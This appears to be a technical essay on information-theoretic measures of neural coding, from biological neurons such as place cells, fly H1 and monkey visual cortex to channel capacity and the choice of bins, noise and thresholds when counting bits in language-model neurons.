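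These values depend on how the rat divides its time as well as on where the cell fires. A spike from the first cell would carry log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, if the rat spent three quarters of its time on the left, and 3 bits if it spent an eighth of its time there, even though the cell would fire in the same places.

Skaggs and colleagues specify that their formula applies to short time bins. If the left-half cell fires 10 times a second when active, its average rate is 5 spikes per second, and the formula gives 5 bits per second. Over 20 milliseconds, an observer gains very nearly 0.1 bits. Over a full second, the observer gains less than 5 bits because later spikes repeat what earlier ones conveyed. If the rat stays on one side for that second, the cell can convey at most 1 bit, which identifies the side.

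For one real place cell, recorded for 29 minutes while a rat searched for food in a cylinder 76 centimetres across, the formula gave 1.82 bits per spike about location. For the same spikes, it gave 0.37 bits per spike about head direction and 0.02 about running speed. As with the simulated neuron, changing the input variable can affect the result more than moderately changing the prior.

The prior also matters when researchers compare conditions. Skaggs and colleagues recorded 50 place cells in two cylinders of the same shape, one with visual landmarks on its wall and the other with landmarks on the distant walls of the room. Bits per spike were higher with the near landmarks, which they interpreted to mean that the cells' preferred areas were more compact. The bit counts alone support this interpretation only if the rats distributed their time similarly in the two cylinders.

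In a second experiment, rats ran through an eight-arm maze with the lights on and off in alternate trials. They visited every arm once per trial, which fixed much of the prior. The average information fell from 0.326 bits per second in the light to 0.278 in the dark. This difference is harder to attribute to where the rats went, although they could still have spent longer in some arms than in others.

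### Noise and natural sounds in the frog

The largest effect of the stimulus comes from a study of hearing. Rieke, Bodnar and Bialek (1995), in *Naturalistic stimuli increase the rate and efficiency of information transmission*, recorded from the nerve fibres that carry signals from the bullfrog's ear to its brain. They compared broad-band noise, which spreads its power over a wide range of frequencies, with sounds that had the amplitude spectrum (the strength at each frequency) of natural sounds.

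The fibres carried two to six times as much information per second about sounds with a natural spectrum as about noise. In one comparison the rate rose from 46 to 133 bits per second, and the information per spike rose from 1.4 to 7.8 bits. These values imply that firing fell from about 33 to 17 spikes per second. The frog's fibres are within the usual range for sensory neurons when tested with noise, but far above it when the sounds have a natural spectrum.

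Part of the difference may come from the method. The researchers reconstructed the sound from the spikes with a linear filter, which adds up a fixed waveform for each spike, and measured how much information the reconstruction preserved. This gives a lower bound, because the spikes may contain information that such a filter cannot extract. With the natural spectrum, the bound was about 90% of the maximum that a spike train with those statistics could carry, so the filter could have missed only a little. With noise, the bound was about 20% of the maximum, so the filter could have missed much more. If it did, the true increase was smaller than threefold.

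One option is to treat natural stimuli as the correct prior. Princeton University's *Physical principles in neural coding and computation*, a guide to the research on the fly, describes an experiment that came close to this. The researchers took the fly outdoors and turned it along the paths of real acrobatic flights while recording from H1. Even when the motion was constant, the cell responded over a range of velocities more than ten times as wide as in the laboratory.

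But the information also rose with the daylight and was still rising as the light approached its midday maximum. "Natural" stimuli can therefore have many different input distributions, and a value for noon would not hold at dusk. The Princeton guide calls the idea that neurons encode natural stimuli more efficiently attractive but controversial.

### When the cell changes with the prior

The example of the longer film changed P(s) and kept the response model fixed, but in a living H1 neuron the response model changes too. Brenner, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2000), in *Adaptive Rescaling Maximizes Information Transmission*, showed the fly a slow random motion 180 times. The velocities had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.3 degrees per second. In a second experiment they doubled every velocity and changed nothing else about the motion.

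The cell responded almost identically to the two films, with its average rate rising only from 69 to 75 spikes per second. Plotting firing rate against velocity gave clearly different curves for the two films, but the curves coincided once the researchers divided each velocity by the standard deviation of its film and each rate by the average rate. A velocity of 4.6 degrees per second in the second film produced roughly the same response as 2.3 in the first. With rapidly changing motion, the same rescaling held for standard deviations from 18 to 180 degrees per second. It failed only for very large standard deviations, when the motion became too fast for the cell to follow.

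A simplified cell shows how this affects bits per spike. Suppose it fires at a constant rate when the velocity exceeds 2.3 degrees per second in its preferred direction, and is otherwise silent. If the velocities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.3, they exceed the threshold 16% of the time, and each spike carries 2.66 bits. If the experimenter doubles the velocities and the threshold stays fixed, they exceed it 31% of the time, and each spike carries only 1.70 bits. But if the cell rescales as H1 does, its threshold moves to 4.6 degrees per second and each spike again carries 2.66 bits. A calculation with a fixed response model would therefore underestimate the adapted cell's information by nearly one bit per spike.

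In the same study, Brenner and colleagues tested whether this adjustment helps the cell transmit information. They kept the distribution of velocities fixed, artificially stretched or squeezed the measured response curve, and recalculated the information. It was highest for the curve as measured. This supports their claim that adaptation maximises information, but only among stretched or squeezed versions of one curve, and a differently shaped curve might transmit more. They also made the calculation for slow motion, where they could treat the firing rate at each moment as the signal.

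Applying a response curve measured under one spread of velocities to another will therefore usually underestimate what the cell conveys once it has adapted. Brenner and colleagues conclude that H1 has a set of response curves and that recent stimuli determine which one applies. Singh and Levy's procedure of putting several priors through one response model therefore has no direct equivalent for H1. To find the information conveyed under another prior, an experimenter has to present the new stimuli, let the cell adapt and measure the response again.

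Adaptation takes time, so the result can also depend on when the measurement begins. After a sudden change in the spread of rapidly varying velocities, H1 took several seconds to adapt, with different times for increases and decreases. Fairhall, Lewen and colleagues (2001) found in *Multiple timescales of adaptation in a neural code* that the fly neuron's average firing rate continued to drift for a long time after a change. The adjustment that maximises information was faster, on a timescale consistent with the time an ideal observer would need to estimate the new spread from the incoming stimuli. Something like the old response model operates under the new prior only until that adjustment is complete. This interval is too short for a two-hour recording like the one that produced the 1.53 bits.

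## Monkey visual neurons: reporting the maximum over all priors

A researcher who does not want to defend any one prior can report the channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any permitted prior gives. Gershon, Wiener and colleagues calculated this capacity for monkey visual neurons in *Coding strategies in monkey V1 and inferior temporal cortices* (1998). The capacities were about three to four times the information that the same neurons conveyed about the patterns the monkeys saw.

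### From patterns to spike counts

V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and its neurons respond strongly to simple features such as a bar at a particular angle. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage, often need a more complex shape to respond strongly. Gershon and colleagues asked whether the two areas also differ in how reliably their neurons respond. They reanalysed earlier recordings from awake monkeys, which included 19 inferior temporal neurons. They report 42 V1 neurons, but the two V1 groups they describe contain 13 and 28, a total of 41.

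The monkeys saw black-and-white patterns made of small squares. Each pattern stayed on the screen for about a third of a second. All the patterns in a set appeared about equally often, so the prior was uniform. The response was the number of spikes in roughly 300 milliseconds. Earlier work had found that this count carries about 80% of the information in the full response of these neurons.

To calculate capacity, the researchers needed the cell's response to every possible picture, not just the ones they had shown. They solved this by sorting pictures according to the average number of spikes each one produces, μ. If two pictures produce the same average, they treated them as the same stimulus. The prior over pictures then becomes a prior over average counts, and the formula for mutual information otherwise stays the same. For the response model P(n|μ), the probability of n spikes on one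 presentation when the average is μ, Gershon and colleagues used a bell curve centred on μ. They cut it off at zero, because a cell cannot fire a negative number of spikes, and rescaled the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. The variance σ² depends only on the average count:

log σ² = b + m log μ

They fitted b and m separately for each cell. The median slope m was 1.43 and 1.18 in the two V1 groups and 0.82 in the inferior temporal cortex. Doubling the average count therefore multiplies the variance by about 2.7 and 2.3 in the V1 groups, but only about 1.8 in the inferior temporal cortex.

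The Poisson distribution, a common model of spike counts in which the variance equals the average, fitted the data much worse. It would have raised the information estimate by 0.23 bits on average, more than half of what the neurons transmitted. With the cut-off bell curve, the estimates almost exactly matched those from an independent method based on an artificial neural network.

### Transmitted information and capacity

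The table gives the averages for each group. "Transmitted information" is the mutual information under the experiment's own prior.

| Neurons | Patterns shown | Transmitted information (bits per presentation) | Channel capacity (bits per presentation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, first group (13) | 128 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| V1, second group (28) | 16 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Inferior temporal (19) | 32 | 0.41 | 1.13 |

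These figures are bits per presentation, and dividing them by the mean number of spikes per presentation gives bits per spike. A neuron that conveys 0.4 bits and fires ten spikes on an average presentation conveys 0.04 bits per spike.

Gershon and colleagues prefer capacity because an experimenter can nearly always raise or lower the transmitted information by changing how often each stimulus appears. For example, alternating a cell's most effective pattern with a blank screen would probably raise it, while showing mostly patterns that drive the cell about equally would lower it. The problem is worse in their comparison of brain areas, because the V1 and inferior temporal neurons were tested with different sets of patterns.

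The two areas were similar by either measure. V1 neurons had a wider range of spike counts, with median maximums of 54 and 31 compared with 24 in the inferior temporal cortex, but their responses also varied more from one presentation to the next, which roughly cancelled out the difference.

Part of the gap between 0.33 and 1.26 bits could come from a wider range of average counts rather than from the prior. The calculation assumes that some picture exists for every average in the permitted range, including averages that none of the tested patterns produced.

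### Capacity still depends on the range

Without a cap on the spike count, the capacity is infinite. We can always add another input that produces so many more spikes that its responses hardly overlap with the rest. N inputs that a receiver can tell apart perfectly carry log₂ N bits, and N can grow without limit.

Gershon and colleagues set the cap from the data, allowing for each cell only priors under which nearly all spike counts would fall between the lowest and highest counts they had observed. In the few cases where they made this rule ten times stricter, the capacity changed by no more than 5%. But the highest observed count may be too low, because the patterns may not have included the one that makes the cell fire most. When they assumed that every cell could fire 25% faster than its observed maximum, capacity rose by a median of 8.5% (range 0.8% to 20.9%).

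8.5% of a 1.26-bit capacity is about 0.1 bits. A perfectly reliable cell with 25% more distinguishable responses would gain log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits. Real cells gain less because their responses vary most at high counts, which makes the extra counts hard to tell apart.

### How the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the best prior

Gershon and colleagues searched for the best prior with a general-purpose optimisation program. Mutual information has no lower peaks on which such a search could get stuck. The standard method, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in the 1970s, is simpler. It starts from any prior that gives every input some probability, and repeatedly shifts probability towards inputs whose responses stand out from the average response. For each input x, the distinctiveness of the responses is

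D(x) = Σ_r P(r|x) log₂[P(r|x)/P(r)]

The average of D(x) over the prior is the mutual information. The algorithm multiplies each input's probability by 2^D(x), then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

For example, a cell might fire one spike on half the presentations of a pattern and never fire for a blank screen. If the two inputs are equally likely, the cell fires on a quarter of all presentations. For the blank screen, D is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. For the pattern, it is ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75), or 0.208 bits. The multipliers are 1.333 and 1.155, which change the probabilities of the blank screen and the pattern from 0.5 each to 0.536 and 0.464.

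| | Probability of blank screen | D for blank screen | D for pattern | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After one iteration | 0.536 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| Best prior | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The blank screen gains probability because the cell's response to it is completely reliable. At the best prior, the two values of D are equal. The general condition for the best prior is that every input with nonzero probability has a D equal to the capacity and no unused input has a higher D (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024, *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*).

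The capacity lies between the average and the largest value of D, so after one iteration it must be between 0.317 and 0.381 bits. A researcher can stop when the gap between these bounds is small enough. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) points out that no similar test exists for how close the current prior is to the best one. Very different priors can give almost the same information.

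### Why the best prior consists of a few separate points

For every neuron that Gershon and colleagues analysed, the best prior gave the highest probability to an average of zero spikes. A few small groups of higher averages had somewhat lower probabilities, and the averages between them had almost none. The positions of these groups differed from neuron to neuron.

Gaps appear because neighbouring inputs produce overlapping responses. If one picture produces 10 spikes on average and another 11, a single count is rarely enough to tell which was shown. Moving probability from one of them to a picture with a more distant average makes the responses easier to tell apart.

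Suppose the best prior used infinitely many inputs within a limited range. By the condition on D, D would equal the capacity at all of them. For many kinds of noise, D is an analytic function of the input, so its behaviour in one small region determines it everywhere. If such a function has the same value at infinitely many points in a limited range, it has that value throughout the range, so D would equal the capacity there too. *Capacity Achieving Peak Power Limited Probability Measures* (2014) shows that, under its conditions on the noise, this leads to a contradiction, so the best prior can use only a finite number of inputs.

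Similar results hold for counts. *The Binomial Channel* (2026) treats a response that counts successes in n trials, where the input is the probability of success, and proves that every best prior has at most n + 1 points. For Poisson counts, *Structural Results and Improved Upper Bounds on the Capacity* (2018) proves that the best prior is discrete when the average input, the maximum input or both are limited. But *Phase Transitions of the Additive Uniform Noise Channel* (2025) shows that the best prior can become partly continuous when the noise is spread evenly over a fixed interval and some inputs are penalized more than others. None of these proofs covers the exact response model that Gershon and colleagues used, so for their cells the evidence for a discrete best prior is the numerical search.

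The number of points in the best prior depends on the noise. K inputs can carry at most log₂ K bits, so a capacity of 1.26 bits needs at least three. Abbott and Machta (2017) found in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems* that as noise falls, the capacity approaches about three quarters of log₂ K. The points also move closer together, and the best prior approaches the smooth curve used in the small-noise approximation for Singh and Levy's neuron. For Poisson counts with a high maximum, the lowest point is at zero and the next is at an average of about 2.5 spikes, which is 63% as probable as the point at zero.

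The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm changes only the probabilities of a fixed list of inputs. If the input is continuous, a researcher can choose the list from a fine grid or adjust the input values as well as their probabilities. *Optimizing information transmission in optogenetic Wnt signaling* (2025), a study of signalling inside cells, alternates the algorithm with steps that move the input values to increase the information.

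### Searching for the best sounds for a grasshopper's ear

Gershon and colleagues calculated the best prior from old recordings. In *Testing the Efficiency of Sensory Coding with Optimal Stimulus Ensembles*, Machens, Gollisch and colleagues (2005) searched for it while recording. They were testing the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that sensory neurons are adapted to the stimuli in an animal's natural habitat. If so, the sounds a neuron encodes best should resemble the sounds the animal normally hears.

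The recordings came from single auditory nerve fibres in locusts. With steady tones that differed only in loudness, the best prior gave 29.3 bits per second, and a simpler prior that ignored the variability of the responses gave 28.4. So the exact shape of the prior mattered little, as long as most of the probability lay between 25 and 55 decibels, where this cell's firing rate rises with loudness.

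Fluctuating sounds are too varied to test one by one. Machens and colleagues used 80-millisecond snippets of a tone whose loudness varied at random, and described each snippet by the mean and standard deviation of its loudness. They allowed only priors that form a bell curve over these two quantities. The search then repeated the following steps:

1. Draw ten snippets from the current prior and play each one 10 or 25 times.
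2. Estimate the probability of each response to each snippet, and use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find the best probabilities for all the snippets tested so far.
3. Fit a new bell curve to those probabilities and draw the next snippets from it.

In *Adaptive sampling by information maximization*, Machens had tried this procedure on a simulated neuron. Inputs from the initial prior gave at most about 300 bits per second, while the adapted prior gave about 670 after 20 minutes of simulated recording. Different starting points led to different final priors that gave about the same information.

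In the locust, the information levelled off after about 20 rounds. It reached about 48 bits per second when the response was defined as the number of spikes in 80 milliseconds, and about 420 when it was defined as the pattern of spikes in 2-millisecond bins. Changing the definition of the response raised the estimated capacity almost ninefold, far more than the 25% higher firing rate did in the monkey neurons. The best sounds for the timing code produced about 200 to 300 spikes a second, so 420 bits per second is roughly 1.4 to 2.1 bits per spike.

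The best sounds for the spike count covered the cell's whole range of firing rates, and how much they fluctuated hardly mattered. The best sounds for spike timing had medium average loudness and strong, rapid fluctuations. Neither background sounds, such as rustling grass, nor grasshopper songs taken as a whole matched the best sounds for timing. The natural sounds that did match came almost entirely from the songs, and usually marked the beginnings of the short "syllables" that matter to grasshoppers choosing a mate. Some of the best priors fluctuated even more strongly than these parts of the songs.

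Machens and colleagues conclude that the receptors are optimised for a few important sounds rather than for the average natural sound. The match with the songs does not show that the ear evolved to suit them, because simple model neurons also respond best to strong fluctuations. The researchers think it more likely that ears and songs evolved together.

The best prior is less certain than the capacity. When Machens and colleagues applied the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm directly to the data for steady tones, small differences in the data could produce completely different priors, so they smoothed the prior as much as they could while keeping 99% of the maximum information. The receptors also adapt to recent sounds, so the response model may have shifted during the search, as it did in the fly's H1 neuron when the spread of velocities changed.

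Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2025), in *ML-PWS*, made a similar search without new recordings. They trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the spikes of 50 salamander retinal cells responding to a moving bar. They then varied two properties of the bar's motion, keeping its overall variance fixed, and used the network to predict the responses. In these predictions, the best motion gave far more information than the one in the experiment. But it is the best of only one family of motions, and the prediction relies on a model fitted to a different stimulus. Reinhardt and colleagues propose testing the result by playing the predicted best stimulus to real cells.

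### A limit for inputs that the cell may never receive

One objection to capacity is that it may depend on inputs that a cell never receives. McDonnell and colleagues calculated that a model neuron reaches capacity for interval timing when its input jumps at random between three levels. They consider continuously varying inputs more plausible, and point out that a real neuron's input may change too slowly for such jumps.

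Goldfein and Marzen (2026), in *Predictions for and lack of maximal information transmission in the neuromuscular junction*, compared the best prior with one based on measurements for the connection between nerve and muscle in the fruit fly. The input is the concentration of a chemical that the nerve releases, and the output is the electrical current in the muscle. The best distribution of concentrations had very little in common with the one derived from measurements of how often each release site releases the chemical. Their calculation is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it does not support the idea that real inputs resemble the best prior.

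McDonnell and colleagues reply that capacity is an upper limit and does not have to describe normal use. This answers the objection as long as nobody presents capacity as the amount a cell usually conveys. If Gershon and colleagues' response model and range are correct, an average neuron in their first V1 group can convey at most 1.26 bits through its spike count in one presentation, whatever the monkey sees. The usual amount could be close to 1.26 bits or close to zero. This limit covers only the spike count, and Gershon and colleagues expect that including spike timing would raise capacity by about 25%.

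Capacity does not limit bits per spike either, because a reliable cell's bits per spike keep rising as its preferred stimulus becomes rarer. Machens and colleagues considered maximising bits per spike instead of bits per second, but expected this to make spikes ever rarer until the cell hardly fired.

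## Artificial neurons without noise: what must be decided before bits can be counted

Every recorded neuron in the earlier experiments responded a little differently each time the same stimulus appeared. In a trained language model, the weights are fixed, so the same text always produces the same activation in a given neuron, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. For each text, the response model P(r|s) is therefore 1 for a single activation and 0 for all others.

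This simplifies the formula for mutual information. The term log₂[P(r|s)/P(r)] becomes log₂[1/P(r)], and the average over texts is

I(S;R) = Σ_r P(r) log₂[1/P(r)] = H(R)

The information that a unit carries about the whole text equals the entropy of its activation, which depends on how precisely the researcher records the activation. If both the input and the activation could vary continuously and the researcher recorded the activation with unlimited precision, the information would be infinite. Text consists of separate tokens, so for a language model the information cannot exceed the entropy of the texts. A single activation could reach that limit by taking a different value for every text. If the computer stores the activation as a 16-bit number, the information is also limited to 16 bits, and neither limit depends on what the unit detects.

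To get a more meaningful figure, a researcher must decide which property of the text to ask about, how finely to distinguish activations, and what counts as an event. A dispute that began in 2017 shows how much the figure can depend on the second decision.

### The information-plane dispute

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked the information in each layer of a small network during training. The network had 12 binary inputs and learned to sort their 4,096 possible patterns into two classes. All patterns were equally likely, so the entropy of the input was 12 bits. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each neuron used the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

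To calculate information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal intervals, or bins, and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. They then plotted each layer on the information plane, a graph with the layer's information about the input on one axis and its information about the class on the other.

During the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the class. Over thousands more passes, they lost information about the input, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called "compression". They attributed compression to random fluctuations in the weight updates, and believed it largely explained why such networks do not just memorise their training data. They also warned that interpreting single neurons could be meaningless, because many different sets of weights worked almost equally well.

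In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged the result. According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), they argued that the compression came from the shape of tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1. A large input and a very large input therefore give almost the same activation, and as the weights grow, more activations fall into the outermost bins. Saxe and colleagues did not see the same pattern with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected the estimation method behind this criticism, and *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* observed both phases again.

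Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true mutual information in the tanh network could not have changed. Because tanh is strictly increasing, the 4,096 patterns produce 4,096 different states in every layer, for all weights except a set with probability zero. Each layer therefore carries 12 bits about the input before, during and after training. The binned estimate fell because more patterns landed in the same bins. When they narrowed the bins, the curves approached a flat line at 12 bits.

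### One neuron at three resolutions

A single tanh neuron can reproduce the problem. Suppose it receives one of eight equally likely inputs, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 1, and multiplies the input by a weight w before applying tanh. Training gradually increases w. The table shows how many bits the neuron's output carries about the input when the researcher divides the output range, −1 to 1, into 2, 16 or 256 equal intervals.

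| Weight w | 2 levels (bits) | 16 levels (bits) | 256 levels (bits) | Exact activation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 3.00 |

When w is 0.1, the four positive inputs give activations of 0.050, 0.149, 0.245 and 0.336. With 16 levels, each level is 0.125 wide, so 0.149 and 0.245 share a level. The negative inputs mirror the positive ones. Four levels then contain one input each and two contain two, so the information is 4 × ⅛ × 3 + 2 × ¼ × 2 = 2.5 bits. When w is 1, the activations are 0.462, 0.905, 0.987 and 0.998. The last three share the top level, and the information falls to 1.81 bits.

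With 16 levels, the neuron seems to gain information and then lose it, much as the layers did in the information plane. With two levels, the information stays constant, because the neuron conveys only the sign of its input at every weight. With 256 levels, the information starts at its maximum and falls only when the weight is very large. Each value is correct for the rounding used to compute it.

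The exact activation gives 3 bits in every row only because the eight inputs are equally likely. If one input appeared 93% of the time and the other seven 1% each, every entry in the last column would be 0.56 bits.

### Adding noise to the network itself

To get a measure that was finite and changed with the weights, Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden neuron and trained the network with this noise in place. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses how this differs from binning. Bins exist only in the researcher's calculation, while noise inside the network also limits what later layers can read.

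With noise, the information is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of activations that remain distinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with one tanh neuron and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where the first three belong to one class and the last to the other. With β at 0.01, the four activations move apart as the weight starts to grow. If they are all distinguishable and equally likely, the neuron carries 2 bits. As the weight grows further, the three activations from the same class merge, and the information falls towards 0.81 bits, the same as for the reliable cell that picked out one picture in four. If the noise is large enough to blur those three activations from the start, the information only rises, because the two classes move apart. Whether the neuron "compresses" can thus depend on the amount of noise.

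The same thing happened in the network from the 2017 study. With β at 0.005, information about the input fell as the network gathered inputs of the same class into tight clusters. The clusters still formed with β at 0.01, but the information hardly fell.

Goldfeld and colleagues' results support part of each side's case. Compression can really occur in a noisy network, and saturation of tanh was its main cause in this one. But compression does not require saturation, because a version of the network with no nonlinear function also lost information. Compression also does not seem to be what makes a network perform well on new data. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights so that most neurons did not saturate, the compression disappeared and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% before.

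One way to choose the noise for a bit count is to measure how much the network tolerates. Goldfeld and colleagues tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. It made about 50 errors on 10,000 images without noise, 51 with the noise level β at 0.1, 86 with β at 0.2 and 2,200 with β at 0.5. This rules out very large noise but leaves a wide choice below 0.1. That choice affects the count, because halving β adds about 1 bit if a unit's activations are spread smoothly over a range much wider than the noise. The test used networks trained with noise, and a model trained without it might tolerate less.

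Dropout already adds noise to some networks during training by randomly switching off a fraction D of the neurons at each step. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate that a code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)^N of its capacity after N such layers, while a code that corrects errors can keep 1 − D. With 20% dropout and ten layers, the first code keeps 11% and the second can keep 80%. But developers normally turn dropout off when training ends, so it provides no noise when the finished model processes text.

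### When a model's state identifies its prompt

When Goldfeld and colleagues measured each layer of the digit network as a whole, they found about 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training, even with only two bins per neuron. Nearly every one of their 10,000 images had its own combination of bins, so the figure was about log₂ 10,000 and reflected the number of images. With 1,000 images, it could not have exceeded 10 bits.

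The entropy of single neurons showed a change during training that the figure for the whole layer did not. In the third layer, the binned entropy of most neurons fell gradually, by an average of at least 0.002 nats per pass through the data (one nat is 1.44 bits). Over the 128 passes, this comes to about 0.37 bits per neuron.

In 2025 Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved a related result for language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if two different inputs never give the same output. The theorem concerns the list of numbers that a model holds at the last token of a prompt. It applies to transformers, the standard design of language model, under these conditions:

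- The vocabulary and the length of the prompts are finite.
- The model's operations are analytic functions, which are smooth everywhere. This excludes ReLU, because its graph has a corner at zero.
- The weights start at random values drawn from a continuous distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

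Under these conditions, any two different prompts give different final states with probability 1. The proof treats the distance between the two states as an analytic function of the weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. For any two different prompts, some choice of weights gives different final states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. The proof then shows that training has probability zero of moving the weights onto the set where the distance is zero.

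The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding on a real computer could still give two different prompts the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared billions of pairs of states from different prompts in six language models and found no collisions. Prompts outside the sample could collide, but any such collisions are too rare to matter much to a bit count.

If every prompt has its own state, the state's information about the prompt equals the entropy of the prompt distribution, so it depends only on the distribution we assume. It is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely prompts and 20 bits for 1,048,576. The theorem also holds before training, so the figure is the same for a model with random weights as for a trained one.

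### Choosing a property of the text

A researcher can avoid this by measuring information about one property of the text rather than the whole text. Skaggs and colleagues took a similar approach when they measured what a place cell conveys about location, head direction and running speed. Texts that share a property still differ in other ways, so the activation varies among them. This variation takes the place of noise, much as the random arrival of synaptic events did in Singh and Levy's simulated neuron.

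For a text x and a property with value y, the response model becomes

P(r|y) = Σ_x P(x|y) P(r|x)

The weights fix P(r|x), the distribution of the unit's response r to a text x, but P(x|y) is the mix of texts that share a value y of the property. In a unit without noise, all the spread in P(r|y) comes from this mix. A new text collection will therefore usually change P(r|y) as well as the prior P(y), even though the weights are the same. To vary only the prior, a researcher has to change how often each value of the property appears while keeping the mix of texts within each value the same.

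For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, including 100 about the Gospels and 100 about computer security. The neuron has an event on 20 prompts, ten from each of these two groups, and these 20 are the only prompts whose next word is "John".

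When an event occurs, the researcher knows that the next word is "John". This is true of 20 prompts in 1,000, so the event carries log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, about whether that word comes next. It carries much less about whether the prompt concerns the Gospels. It raises that probability from 10% to 50%, so Brenner and colleagues' formula gives 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9), or 0.74 bits. If the researcher removes the security prompts, every event comes from a Gospel prompt. Gospel prompts make up 100 of the remaining 900, so each event now carries log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, about whether the prompt concerns the Gospels, even though the neuron's activation on each remaining prompt is unchanged.

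Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers should look at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. An automated description of when the "John" neuron activates does not mention "John". In the sample, the neurons contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. A neuron that looks imprecise when the chosen property is the topic may look precise when the property is the next word the model will write.

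### Defining an event when no activation is zero

In models that use ReLU, many activations are exactly zero, and a researcher can count any other value as an event, as one study of Meta's OPT models does. More recent models, including Llama 3.1, use gated neurons. Each neuron computes two numbers from its input, a gate g and a second value u, and its activation is

a = u × g / (1 + e^(−g))

The function applied to g, called SiLU, gives 2.86 when g is 3 and −0.14 when g is −3. Multiplying these values by u gives activations of 5.72 and −0.28 when u is 2, and −5.72 and 0.28 when u is −2. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and it is almost never exactly zero. If the researcher counted every nonzero activation as an event, the neuron would have an event on practically every token, and the events would carry almost no information.

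Positive and negative activations both matter. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how a neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running total, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of that list. The "John" neuron acts through its negative activations, and a threshold that counted only large positive values would miss them.

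In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. But the estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Lowering the threshold above which its activations count as events would make events more frequent and change what they indicate.

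Researchers often set thresholds by percentile. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have most of their effect when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. These are reasonable places to look for events, but a percentile threshold fixes the firing frequency in advance. If a noiseless unit has events on a fraction f of tokens, each event carries log₂(1/f) bits about the text so far. With a threshold at the 97th percentile, f is 3%, and every neuron gets 5.06 bits per activation, whatever it detects. Counting activations below the 3rd percentile as the same kind of event doubles the frequency and reduces the figure to 4.06 bits. A threshold set on one text collection may also give a different frequency on another.

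This concern also applies to the results that such thresholds depend on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the findings of Tigges and colleagues are based on, and suggests repeating the tests on nonsense text, newly invented patterns and malicious prompts.

Another option is to rank neurons against one another on each token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of activations and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. The same error limit therefore gives different bit counts in different models. If all neurons were kept equally often, learning that a neuron was kept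 would give about 1.4 bits in the smallest model and 2.2 bits in the largest, compared with 3.7 bits at 7.8%.

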